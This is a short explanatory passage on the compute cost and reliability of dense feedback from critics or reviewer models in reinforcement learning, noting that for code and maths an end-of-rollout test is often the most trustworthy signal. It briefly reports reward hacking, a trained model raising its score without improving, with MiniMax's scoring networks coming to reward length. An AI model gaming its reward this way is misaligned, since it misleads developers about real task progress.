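Denser feedback takes extra computation, whether it comes from a critic or from a second model that reads each rollout and comments on it. The second model adds at least 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it reads. The critic's predictions and the second model's comments can also be wrong, and the model being trained may learn to raise its score without getting better at the task. MiniMax saw this when its scoring networks began to reward length. For code and maths, a test at the end of a rollout is often the only signal a developer can fully trust.
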